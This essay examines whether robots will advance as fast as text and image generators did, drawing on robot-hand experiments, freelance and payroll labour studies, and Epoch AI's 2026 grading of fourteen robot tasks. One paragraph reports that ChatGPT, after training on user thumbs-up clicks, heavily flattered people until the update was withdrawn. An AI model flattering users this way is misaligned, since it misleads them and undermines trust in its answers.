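# Whether robots will advance as fast as text and image generators, and how soon they might displace manual labour

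## The question, and what makes manual work hard for machines

A general-purpose robot can do many different manual tasks without being rebuilt or reprogrammed for each one. Engineers have pursued the idea for decades. Meanwhile, industry has bought robot arms that are each set up for one job, such as welding, painting, loading or packing. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, cites an estimate in its *Technical Manual* that workplaces worldwide had more than 2 million robots at the end of 2018.

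Between about 2018 and 2023, programs that write and draw went from research projects to mass use, and people began to ask whether robots would advance as quickly at manual work. Some are sure they will. In *Why Robotics Needs Its ChatGPT Moment*, Wang (2025) compared the state of robotics to that of language processing in 2017, just before its rapid rise. Wang argued that companies should stop writing rules for each job and instead train large models, known as robot foundation models, on broad records of images and movements. The piece offers no measurements, so it is more useful as a statement of the claim than as evidence for it.

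The claim combines two separate questions. The first is whether robots' capabilities will improve as abruptly as those of text and image generators did. The second is how fast capable robots would displace workers, meaning the loss of jobs, hours or hiring because machines do work that people did.

Even if robots advance as fast as text and image generators, they might not displace manual workers as quickly. A text generator reaches new users through phones or computers they already own, but someone has to manufacture, ship, maintain and pay for each robot, which then competes on cost with a worker who is already there. Robots also have to be reliable. One that lifts a glass successfully nine times out of ten may look good in a video, but it fails too often to be useful for washing dishes. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that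 electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories, and that the robotaxi company Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. He concludes that societies usually have time to react to a breakthrough but usually waste it.

The comparison with electricity may hold only in part. Factories had to reorganize around electric motors before they gained much, but a robot that fits into a workplace built for people might require less reorganization. That is a large part of the case for the humanoid, a robot with a roughly human shape, usually with two arms and two legs but sometimes with a wheeled base. Robots could also displace workers without having broad capabilities, because a machine that does only one job well can still take that job from people.

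### Programmed robots and learned policies

Picking up a glass is an example of what robot engineers call manipulation. The term covers grasping, moving, assembling and otherwise handling objects, but not moving about.

A conventional industrial robot would do it by the teach-and-repeat technique (OSHA, 1987). A trained operator uses a portable control box, the teach pendant, to move the arm through the job step by step: up or down, left or right, in or out, clockwise or counterclockwise. The arm moves slowly during teaching; the American standard of the time recommended no more than 250 millimetres a second. The controller stores the steps and then plays them back at working speed. Most robots still get their instructions through a teach pendant, according to OSHA's manual. ISO (2025), the international standards body, calls the resulting set of instructions for one specific task a "task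 program" in its draft robotics vocabulary.

To pick up the glass, the program might lower the gripper to a stored point, close it to a stored width and raise it. This works as long as every glass arrives at the same spot, upright and the same size. If a glass is five centimetres to the left, the gripper misses it or knocks it over. Factories therefore spend a good deal on conveyors, clamps and fixtures that keep the scene constant. Such a place is called a structured environment. In an unstructured environment, such as a home or a building site, nobody has arranged things for the robot, and objects, layout and people change. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) makes the same distinction, describing robots as common in factories and wanted in homes and hospitals.

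The contrast isn't absolute, because many industrial robots have sensors. A camera can find the glass, and the robot can adjust its stored path to reach it. But a programmer has to anticipate the kinds of variation the robot will meet, and in a kitchen these include stemmed glasses, wet glasses, and glasses behind the milk.

A learned policy works differently. The policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into movements, and here training produces it, with no one writing out the steps. Camera images and the current positions of the joints go in; movement commands come out; then the cycle repeats, many times a second. The robot hand that the AI company OpenAI showed in 2018 received a new command every 80 milliseconds, or 12.5 times a second, as OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018) records. (Halving the interval brought no noticeable improvement on the real robot.)

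Each movement changes what the cameras show next. At first the glass is in plain view and the arm only has to approach it. As the gripper gets close, it blocks the camera's view just when position matters most. When the fingers touch the glass, it slides a little, so the next image shows a scene changed by the policy's own last command. The cameras can't show how heavy or slippery the glass is, so the first real information about either comes when the lift begins. A poor command can also lead to a position that the training never covered, where the next command will probably be worse. Language models have a version of this problem, since each word they produce becomes part of the input for the next. However, their text stays where they put it, and a reader can delete a bad paragraph but can't undo a broken glass.

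Training data for such a policy comes largely from teleoperation and reinforcement learning. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely, often by moving a device whose motion the robot copies, while the system records images, joint positions and commands. People also use teleoperation just to get work done, so a video of a robot clearing a table proves little about what the robot can do on its own until its makers disclose who was in control. In reinforcement learning, the robot learns by trial and error, with a reward for success. Researchers usually run this in simulation, where practice is fast and nothing breaks.

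Wherever the training data comes from, the important test for unstructured places is transfer, which means success with objects, places, tasks or robot bodies that were absent from that data. The usual measure is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task without human help. A robot that reliably handles the twelve glasses in the laboratory cupboard has achieved something very different from one that reliably handles anybody's glasses, but both can have the same published success rate.

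### Moravec's paradox

Researchers noticed long ago that seeing and moving are harder for machines than arithmetic, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but hard and perhaps impossible to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old.

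Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Seeing, balancing and grasping depend on large, old parts of the brain, which hold what he called a billion years of experience of the world. These parts work so well that people can lift a glass without conscious effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. It feels hard because people are not yet good at it, though Moravec thought it was not all that hard in itself.

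Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, found the explanation important but inadequate. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) noted that basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers pass information to one another far faster than people do. He proposed that for a skill to be hard for machines, it must be old and getting better at it must have greatly increased survival and reproduction. Sight and movement meet both conditions.

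He also argues that evolution did not write the skills themselves into the genes. By his figures, the human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information and the connections in a brain about 100 terabytes, so genes can specify little more than the brain's general design, some basic instincts and its way of learning. A child still has to learn to hold a cup, and does so with an exceptionally good learning procedure. The paradox therefore leaves room for a machine with a worse procedure to catch up, if it can train on far more examples than a person meets in a lifetime. Machines had that many examples of written language but not of grasping. Erdil accordingly expected software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics to be automated before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons, though he called this picture speculative.

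The main reason to doubt the paradox is that nobody has tested it. Narayanan argues that a fair test would take a sample of all tasks and rate how difficult each one is for people and for machines. AI researchers instead discuss a skewed sample. They are bored by tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, and do little serious work on tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. With both groups left out, the remaining tasks will seem to show that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, whether or not this is true of tasks in general.

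Narayanan offers computer vision as a counterexample. It was a standard illustration of the paradox until object recognition improved sharply around 2012 and 2013. The improvement came from deep learning. Scientists had largely worked out the ideas behind it before Moravec's book appeared, but they still needed to use graphics chips to run it.

The sampling objection is a good argument against treating the paradox as a law about all tasks. It is weaker against the plainer observation that housework and building work have resisted automation, because people pay for those tasks and nobody picked them to make a point. The vision episode is a more serious problem because it undermines the paradox as a forecast. Machines can fail at a skill for decades and then improve quickly, and how long ago the skill evolved doesn't tell us when that will happen. Narayanan calls it false comfort to assume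 that robotics must improve slowly because it is hard.

### OpenAI's robot hand

In May 2017, OpenAI set out to train a human-like robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, believing this would lay the foundation for general-purpose robots. The hand was a commercial model whose design was about 15 years old, and only the software was new.

By July 2017, after two months of work, a simulated robot hand could solve a Rubik's Cube. A year later, the physical hand could only turn a block to a requested orientation. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) announced in October 2019 that the physical hand had solved the cube, more than two years after the work began.

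Existing software worked out which faces of the cube to turn, and *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) described the key problem as sensing and control. In simulation, the 2018 system gathered about a hundred years of experience in 50 hours. But the simulator could not represent the soft rubber of the fingertips or the stretch of the tendons, and there was no widely accepted model even for the forces between two touching objects.

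OpenAI varied the simulator's friction, lighting, object weight and size, and much else, rather than trying to make it more realistic. A policy that could cope with all these versions might also cope with reality. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, found that a policy trained this way, without human demonstrations, also worked on the physical hand. For the cube, the team automated the process with software that widened the range of conditions whenever the policy did well enough.

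A test of the network that estimated the cube's position from camera images shows the size of the gap. When the network was trained without the added variety, its estimates of the cube's orientation were off by about 4 degrees on simulated images and about 129 degrees on real ones. With the variety, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

In ten trials on the physical hand, the best policy succeeded 60 percent of the time when the scramble took 15 face turns to undo, and 20 percent of the time when it took 26, close to the hardest scramble possible. These figures depended on a cube with built-in sensors that reported how far each face had turned. When cameras alone supplied that information, the rates fell to 20 percent and zero.

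The low rates are less surprising given the length of the task. The hardest sequence required 43 successful moves, including flips of the whole cube. If every move carried the same risk, a 20 percent chance of finishing implies that each move succeeded about 96 percent of the time. At 99 percent, the hand would still fail on about a third of cubes. The real failures were concentrated in the first few moves, so the per-move figure is only a rough guide. Manual jobs are mostly long chains of small actions like these, so a robot can look competent at every step and still seldom finish the job.

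Physical equipment caused problems that software teams rarely face. One engineer kept getting better results than his colleagues from the same policy because his faster laptop hid a timing bug. When the team reran its 2018 block-turning policy on the 2019 equipment, the median number of successful turns before a failure fell from 13 to 2, presumably because the setup had changed. MIT Technology Review's *An AI-driven robot hand spent a hundred years teaching itself to rotate* (2018) had described the earlier system as far too clumsy for a factory or a warehouse.

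OpenAI decided in October 2020 to drop robotics research. The decision became public the following summer, when co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the work, said on a podcast that he had disbanded the team. The company confirmed in VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* (2021) that the staff had moved to other projects. By then OpenAI's language model, GPT-3, was producing 4.5 billion words a day for outside apps, and the company had shown DALL-E, which makes pictures from written descriptions.

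In Weights & Biases' *What could make AI conscious?* (2021), Zaremba said his team stopped because robotics, unlike language, lacked the data for pretraining. Pretraining is a first round of training on broad data that equips a model for many tasks before anyone adapts it to a particular one. The team had expected to go very far on experience that the system generated for itself, but GPT-3 had meanwhile shown the value of pretraining, which Zaremba said gave a hundredfold saving. He still believed in the team's approach, and said a company devoted to robots would probably have carried on.

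He saw two ways forward. Someone might find a natural way to collect robot data in bulk, or models might come to understand video as well as they already understood text, which would make it much easier to teach them to handle objects. He expected the video route to need far more computation than text had, and to produce models so large that it would be hard to run them fast enough to steer a robot.

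## How text and image generation advanced, and what it did to jobs

The language models that drew OpenAI away from robotics were no older than its robot hand. The hand could already turn a block to a requested orientation when the company announced GPT-2 in February 2019. GPT-2 could do little more than continue a piece of text plausibly for a few paragraphs, but four years later its successors were in mass use.

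### Text: from GPT-2 to agents

GPT-2 generated text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on about 8 million web pages, which gave it skills that nobody had set out to teach. For example, when researchers put "TL;DR" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article, the model wrote a summary. These summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article, according to OpenAI's own evaluation in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019).

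GPT-3 followed in mid-2020 and was more than a hundred times larger. A user could put a few worked examples of a task in the prompt, and the model would continue the pattern without further training. Some skills seemed to arrive suddenly. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI reported that a version with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) solved two-digit additions and subtractions only about half the time, while the full version, with 175 billion, got all the two-digit additions right. Performance on a single task might not improve for years and then jump, even though the error in predicting the next word had fallen smoothly as models grew, a regularity that researchers call a scaling law.

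Scores on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects give a rough measure of how fast text generators improved. Guessing earns 25 percent, and GPT-3 scored about 44 percent in 2020. GPT-3.5, the family of models behind the first ChatGPT, scored 70 percent, and GPT-4 scored 86 percent in March 2023.

ChatGPT mainly brought a jump in public use. OpenAI launched it on November 30, 2022, but the underlying model had finished training early that year, and software developers had been paying for access to closely related models for months. OpenAI added a free chat window and trained the model to answer questions in conversation.

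Some of the largest later gains drew less public notice. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites a rise in scores on software engineering tests from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. By 2026 the leading models worked as agents. Given a goal, they planned, ran software, checked the results and kept going. They often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

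### Images: from blurry faces to any picture

Image generation started improving earlier, but more slowly. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes pictures, a second is trained to tell them from real photographs, and each improves by competing with the other. The first results were small and blurry. By the end of 2018, researchers at the chip company Nvidia could produce large, sharp portraits of people who did not exist. But a network trained on faces could make only faces, much as a welding robot can only weld.

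DALL-E, which OpenAI showed in January 2021, removed that limit. The company had trained it on about 250 million captioned pictures, and it could draw things that nobody had photographed, such as an armchair in the shape of an avocado. The range of things a model could draw had suddenly widened. Its pictures were still small, and the public could look at samples but not use the model.

A method called diffusion sharply improved picture quality. During training, the system adds random noise to pictures and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's description. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 used this method in April 2022. When OpenAI asked people to compare its pictures with those from the original DALL-E, which was 15 months older, they preferred DALL-E 2's for realism 88.8 percent of the time.

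Public use took off that summer. The image generator Midjourney opened to the public in July, and in August Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download and run on a good home computer. Both were far easier to get than DALL-E 2, though not much better in quality. Since then, image models have become much better at hands, lettering and editing, and the main chat programs can now generate both text and images. After OpenAI added a new image model to ChatGPT in March 2025, 130 million people made 700 million pictures with it in about a week.

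Text and image generators both had surprising abilities well before most people noticed. About two and a half years passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and about a year and a half between DALL-E and the summer of 2022, when image generators drew wide public attention. If robots follow the same path, the decisive advance might come in a laboratory well before most people notice.

### Five conditions behind the fast spread

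Text and image generation had five advantages that help to explain their speed, and robots may or may not share them.

The most basic was ready-made data. People had been writing web pages and captioning photographs for their own purposes for decades, so developers only had to collect the results. GPT-3 trained on a few hundred billion words, and Stable Diffusion drew on a collection of several billion captioned pictures. Developers did have to pay for some material. To teach GPT-3 to follow instructions, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank sample answers, but they produced only tens of thousands of examples. The expensive data was a thin layer on top of a free supply. (Later gains in programming depended more on trial and error with problems that a computer can mark.)

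GPT-2's clumsy summaries were an early sign that one model could attempt tasks it had never been trained for. This meant a company that wanted product descriptions didn't need to commission a special system to write them. But the skill is uneven. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who found that AI help improved people's work on tasks within the model's abilities and could make it less accurate on tasks outside them.

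Users could tolerate this unevenness because errors did little harm. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) point out in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* that someone who wants a text copyedited can paste it into ChatGPT and judge the result at once. A bad result wastes a few seconds. Suppose an image model produces a usable picture only 30 percent of the time. If each attempt is independent, the chance that all ten pictures in a batch fail is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent, so the user nearly always gets a usable one. Repeated attempts don't help a robot with the same success rate if each failure leaves broken glass on the floor. Errors in text do more harm when the user can't spot them. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

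Text and image generators spread quickly mainly because they were cheap to copy. According to Hui, Reshef and Zhou, ChatGPT was free and reached 100 million users. Those users already owned the phones and computers they needed. Each answer takes computing power in a data centre, but many people share the same machines. Mehdi, Lesica and colleagues (2026) of Statistics Canada observe that AI tools can also lower the cost of reproducing creative work, and that distributing it worldwide often costs almost nothing.

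There is less evidence that these systems improve through use. When OpenAI taught GPT-3 to follow instructions, most of the requests it trained on came from customers of an earlier version, so use did show developers what people wanted. But paid contractors, rather than the customers, rated the answers. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Learning directly from the public can go wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI gave users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks a larger role in training, and ChatGPT began to flatter people so heavily that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) named those clicks as a likely part of the cause.

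Text and image generation had all five advantages, so their history can't show which ones were essential. A technology that lacked one might still advance quickly if money or a better method made up for it. The advantages also don't determine what happens to workers, because a machine can produce a great deal without taking anyone's job.

### Freelance writers and illustrators

Economists looked for the first job losses on online freelance platforms, where clients hire people for short projects. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) explains that these markets respond quickly to new technology because turnover is high and regulation is light. They can therefore give early warning of job losses, but they don't represent work in general well. A company can stop buying blog posts immediately, whereas it may keep an employed writer on to do other things.

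Hui and colleagues collected the work histories of about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest freelancing platforms, from January 2022 to April 2023. They measured how writers' work changed after ChatGPT appeared and subtracted the change among freelancers in less affected occupations over the same months. The difference is the effect of ChatGPT if the two groups' work would otherwise have changed in the same way. Writers got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less. The same comparison for designers, artists and illustrators after DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out found 2.1 percent fewer jobs and 5.2 percent lower earnings. The results are more credible because they are so similar for two different technologies, released months apart, and different groups of people.

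A strong record did not protect freelancers, and the most successful may have been hurt most. *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, a summary from INFORMS, the journal's publisher, quotes Hui as saying that each additional 1 percent of past earnings was associated with a further 1.7 percent fall in monthly income. That figure is hard to reconcile with an average loss of only 5.2 percent, so the finding that higher earners lost more is more credible than the 1.7 percent estimate.

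A much larger number comes from *Who is AI replacing?*, by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, which counted job posts. The sample held 1.4 million listings from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Within eight months of ChatGPT's launch, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21 percent relative to posts for "manual-intensive" work, which here still means online work. The paper also found a 17 percent drop in posts for image creation after the image generators arrived, according to the survey of this research in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025).

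The drops of 21 percent and 2 percent are compatible, since job posts measure what clients ask for, while Hui and colleagues measured what each freelancer got. If some freelancers leave as jobs become scarcer, those who stay lose less than the market does. Hui and colleagues could see only profiles that were still active in April 2023, so their figures probably leave out some of the people who had lost the most. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) covers both clients and freelancers on one large platform from September 2021 to August 2023. In the kinds of work that ChatGPT could do, the number of jobs fell more than the number of freelancers competing for them, so each job drew more bids. Some freelancers, mostly those who already had high ratings and good earnings, used ChatGPT to move into programming, where the average job paid about $345 instead of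 $239.

These studies end in 2023, when the models were far weaker than they are now. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Teutloff and colleagues that demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation had fallen by 20 to 50 percent. Stevens, who works at the business payments company Ramp, used its records to follow firms that were buying freelance work in early 2022. The share of these firms' spending that went to freelance platforms fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms had stopped using the platforms.

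Stevens estimates that the firms buying the most freelance work spent only three cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelancers. That would be a very large saving, but the estimate is shaky. For the next heaviest buyers the figure was 30 cents, and neither figure includes the time staff spent using AI. The sample also consists of firms that were hiring freelancers in early 2022, and some would have stopped once their projects ended, with or without ChatGPT. Since AI spending rose by several times as much as freelance spending fell, most of it must have gone to something other than replacing freelancers.

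The latest evidence on particular occupations comes from Chin and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Upwork and so have a commercial interest in the subject. Between early 2023 and early 2025, job posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. In the following year, their share of all posts fell by nearly a third, from about 1.8 to 1.3 percent, while the share for art and illustration fell from about 1.2 to 1.1 percent. Video and animation grew to almost 10 percent of posts, although AI can make video too. Clients may still want someone to deliver a finished film, perhaps using AI to make it.

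Chin and colleagues compared 63 categories of work on Upwork. In 43 of them, the category lost share if people used ChatGPT heavily for that work and gained share if they did not. The remaining 20 showed the opposite. On fixed-price projects, clients offered about 52 percent more for work involving AI than for other work of the same type, so AI was creating some well-paid jobs while removing others.

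Freelancers often both use the tools and fear them. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Twenty-one used AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for people, and 13 reported both. Mostafizur Rahman, a 25-year-old designer, said that AI could now produce in at most 15 minutes a logo that used to take three to five days. The several-hundredfold speedup he described is far greater than any drop in demand that the platform studies found.

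### Young employees in exposed jobs

Freelancing is a small part of the labour market. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied ordinary employment in the United States, using records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do.

They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent from November 2022 to June 2026, and even in the most exposed group it grew by about 4 percent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The study's headline figure is that young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About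 half of that gap therefore reflects growth in other jobs. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier.

The gap came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, with little change in how many left. It was concentrated in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them and was absent where they used it mainly as an aid. This is what one would expect if AI were the cause. But the gap shrinks when the researchers compare occupations with similar levels of education, and it is wider in ADP's records than in national surveys. Some of it began before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

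*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment in Canada generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. That agrees with the American finding of no widespread loss, but the evidence from the two countries differs on young workers. A later Statistics Canada study, reported in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. The decline has other causes. According to *The Weakest Link*, a study of the Canadian youth labour market, young people cluster in entry-level jobs such as cashier and shelf stocker, where vacancies have fallen more sharply than elsewhere.

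Some Canadian evidence is consistent with AI having affected jobs. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations had more trouble finding work than those in less exposed ones, while the rates of losing or leaving a job stayed about the same in both groups. That matches the American pattern of fewer hires without more layoffs. However, the Bank dates the start of the change to 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

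AI's effect on employment is hard to judge even in creative industries, where losses ought to be clearest. Mehdi, Lesica and colleagues report that between November 2022 and November 2025, Canadian employment fell by 26 percent in film and video and by 15 percent in newspaper, magazine and book publishing. In their monthly figures, publishing lost a quarter of its jobs between January 2018 and April 2020, held nearly steady until November 2022, and then shrank by about 5 percent a year. The timing of the second decline fits an effect of AI, but the first was faster and came before ChatGPT. Film employment was unusually high in November 2022 and later fell back to roughly its early 2018 level. Part of that fall came in mid-2023, during the Hollywood strikes.

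### More songs, but not more listening

The gap between what AI produces and what people use is especially wide in music. The streaming service Deezer uses software to detect fully AI-generated tracks, and in April 2026 it was receiving almost 75,000 of them a day, according to its *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). By June the number was about 90,000, and on peak days they made up more than half of all uploads, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Yet Deezer's April figures show that AI tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 percent of listening, and 85 percent of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, mostly from bots that play tracks to collect royalties. If that proportion still holds, people choosing to hear AI music account for less than half a percent of Deezer's streams.

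Deezer keeps the figure low by labelling AI tracks and leaving them out of its recommendations, so listening could be higher on services that don't. Upload counts also make AI's output look more impressive than it is, because new songs compete with decades of existing music and many songs by human musicians find hardly any listeners either. Musicians can still lose money even if they keep their audience. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that Spotify and Apple Music divide a common pool of royalties by each artist's share of total streams. Any AI track that attracts plays, real or fake, can therefore reduce everyone else's share.

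In all these cases, output grew far more than displacement did. Some of the extra output has no audience, some serves people who would never have paid a writer or illustrator, and some comes from writers and illustrators who now produce more. Where AI did replace paid work, clients first stopped posting small jobs, and then employers hired fewer beginners. These changes are slower and harder to see than a wave of layoffs.

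In workplaces, the number of robots in use may be a better guide to job displacement than the number of AI-generated songs on Deezer. Generating a song costs almost nothing, so people upload songs that nobody plays. Running a robot uses electricity and wears out an expensive machine, so few owners will pay for it unless somebody wants the work done. At home, a robot that folds the laundry would mostly replace unpaid work.

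## Fourteen robot tasks graded by Epoch AI in February 2026

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey that Epoch AI published in February, grades robots on fourteen tasks in industry, homes and navigation. Its main finding is that most robots still fall short at tasks nobody trained them for, which text and image generators can attempt.

The survey covers only robots that sense, decide and act without human control. That excludes most industrial robots in use today, which follow a script or a remote operator. In 2018 a robot in Singapore assembled an IKEA chair, but researchers had first given it instructions on how the pieces fit (Bach, 2018, *Watch a Robot Complete Your Most Frustrating Task*). Rivière and Denain asked for a robot that could assemble furniture it had never trained on, and they gave this task their lowest grade.

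For each task, Epoch AI took the best robot it could find, whatever its shape, and assessed its reliability, its cost, its speed compared with a person's, and how well it transferred to new objects and places. It then gave the task one of five grades. At the early research stage, robots have done only fragments of the task. "Significant limits in the lab" means they have shown individual skills under severe constraints, and "validated in the lab" means they can do most of the task fairly reliably in a controlled setting. At the pilot stage, robots are in real use in a small area or with a narrow scope. Production means commercial use with proven economic value.

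| Task | Grade, February 2026 | Speed | What decided the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place warehouse items | Production | Close to a person's, or faster | Over 99% reliable, by roboticists' estimates |
| Inspect things underwater | Production | Not compared | Years of commercial use; no handling required |
| Transport a person inside a building | Pilot | Slow, especially at lifts | Self-driving wheelchairs at an airport; no robot does the whole task |
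| Deliver food | Pilot | About 7 km/h on wheels; drones are faster | Paying customers, but only in small zones |
| Sort packages on a conveyor | Validated in the lab | 4 times slower | About 95% accuracy in an hour-long video |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in the lab | From 1.7 to over 10 times slower | Commercial use for towels, but not for mixed clothing |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in the lab | Slow; some videos run at 10 times real speed | Works in new homes, though often not at the first try |
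| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits in the lab | 27 seconds a plug in an easier test | No attempt inside a cramped case |
| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits in the lab | 3 to 5 times slower | Keys, earphones and shoelaces, but no new locks or objects |
| Water plants | Significant limits in the lab | Up to 2 times slower | Spills, and water poured on leaves |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in the lab | From 40% slower to over 4 times slower | Robots do parts of the job, but none does all of it |
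| Take out the trash | Significant limits in the lab | 10 times slower | No robot has closed the bag |
| Assemble flat-pack furniture | Early research | Not given | A person drives the screws |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | About 2 times slower | A few single dishes; no learning of new recipes |

### Crossing a room and grasping a glass

All three navigation tasks are in real use, compared with only one of the eleven that involve handling things. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. A robot 60 cm wide, for example, would have 15 cm to spare on each side in a 90 cm doorway. A gripper that opens to 10 cm would have only 1.5 cm on each side of a 7 cm glass, so a 10 cm error would make it hit the glass or miss it.

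Mistakes in navigation are also easier to correct, because a robot that drifts off course can steer back, whereas a glass it knocks may have moved or broken. Even a well-placed gripper has to press hard enough to hold the glass without cracking it. Simulators represent such contact poorly, as OpenAI found with its robot hand, so skills learned in simulation carry over to real machines more reliably for navigation than for handling objects.

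A harsh environment can therefore be easier for a robot than a kitchen. The underwater task takes place at least 50 metres down, but the robot only has to film or survey things, with open water around it. The grade would probably have been much lower if the task had been to repair a pipe.

Robots can also handle goods in warehouses if people arrange the workplace for them. Amazon's Vulcan arm works in an area without people and calls for help with items it can't manage. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads boxes from containers, needs an employee to bring it to the right spot. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly reports that robots struggle in unstructured environments, with autonomous vehicles a notable exception.

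### Towels and mixed laundry

Laundry shows how much a robot's success depends on the range of objects it must handle. Cloth is hard for robots because it crumples and creases unpredictably, as Knowable Magazine's *Need laundry folded?* explains. The California company Dyna Robotics began with a simple case, cloth napkins. Its robot arms had to take a napkin from a stack, fold it four times and put it in a bin, according to Pierce's *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (2025). In 24 hours they folded more than 850 napkins without human help, with a 99.4 percent success rate, which means about five failures.

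The main achievement was the length of the run. According to Dyna, many AI models make errors a few hours into a shift, and a person then has to sort them out (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The arms also had to separate a single napkin from the stack and recover when they picked up several. Early versions of the model, DYNA-1, needed frequent help. Dyna trained it with a reward model, a program that scores the robot's work, and had it practise recovering from mistakes (Robotics & Automation News, 2025).

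Dyna put the robot's speed at 60 percent of a person's, which seems too high. At 850 napkins in 24 hours, the robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, so a person would need a full minute. The figure makes more sense if it compares the robot's output over 24 hours with a person's over one eight-hour shift. In that case, a person takes about 20 seconds per napkin, and the robot is about one-fifth as fast.

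The napkin run was a company test, but Dyna's next result came from a working business, Monster Laundry in Sacramento. Dyna's system folded more than 200,000 towels there in three months, or about 2,200 a day, for 10 commercial clients, and 99 percent passed on quality. Dyna Robotics mentioned both "robots" and a single "robot" in its announcement, so the number of machines is unclear and the speed of each can't be calculated.

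Commercial towel folding suits a robot well. The towels vary little, the arms stay in one place, and a badly folded towel can go back on the pile. But large laundries can also use specialized machines. The International Federation of Robotics describes a German system that has loaded towels into folding machines since November 2022, at 500 to 600 textiles an hour. To be worth using, a robot with a learned policy has to do more than one job or suit businesses too small for such equipment.

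Household laundry is much less uniform. The robot company Physical Intelligence reported 95 percent success on T-shirts and shorts but 75 percent on harder items such as jeans. At those rates, its robot would fold about three items badly in a load of ten T-shirts and ten pairs of jeans. The robot also took about twenty times as long as a person on an inside-out T-shirt, and someone had to button shirts before it folded them.

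Dyna's later results show that a robot with a very high completion rate can still do much of its work badly at a new site. Dyna Robotics (2026) reports that DYNA-1 and its successor, DYNA-2, both completed 99.9 percent of tasks in real-world evaluations. But when the company took them to a customer's site without training them there, only 46 percent of DYNA-1's work met the customer's standard, compared with 87 percent of DYNA-2's. The company doesn't name the task, so these results are only loosely comparable with Monster Laundry's 99 percent.

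### Why slowness matters less than poor transfer

Robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain consider transfer the bigger obstacle. They argue that a robot can make up for slow work by working 20 hours a day. That is only 2.5 times as long as an eight-hour shift, so a robot that is four times slower than a person, like the package sorter in the survey, does just five hours' worth of a person's work each day. Unless the robot is very cheap, speed is a more serious problem in workplaces than they suggest.

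Some robots are already fast enough. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reported in December that a machine from the French company Gobano had worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry. By the company's figures, it had a 99.5 percent success rate and 68 percent of a worker's throughput. It therefore did about 12 hours of human work, or one and a half eight-hour shifts.

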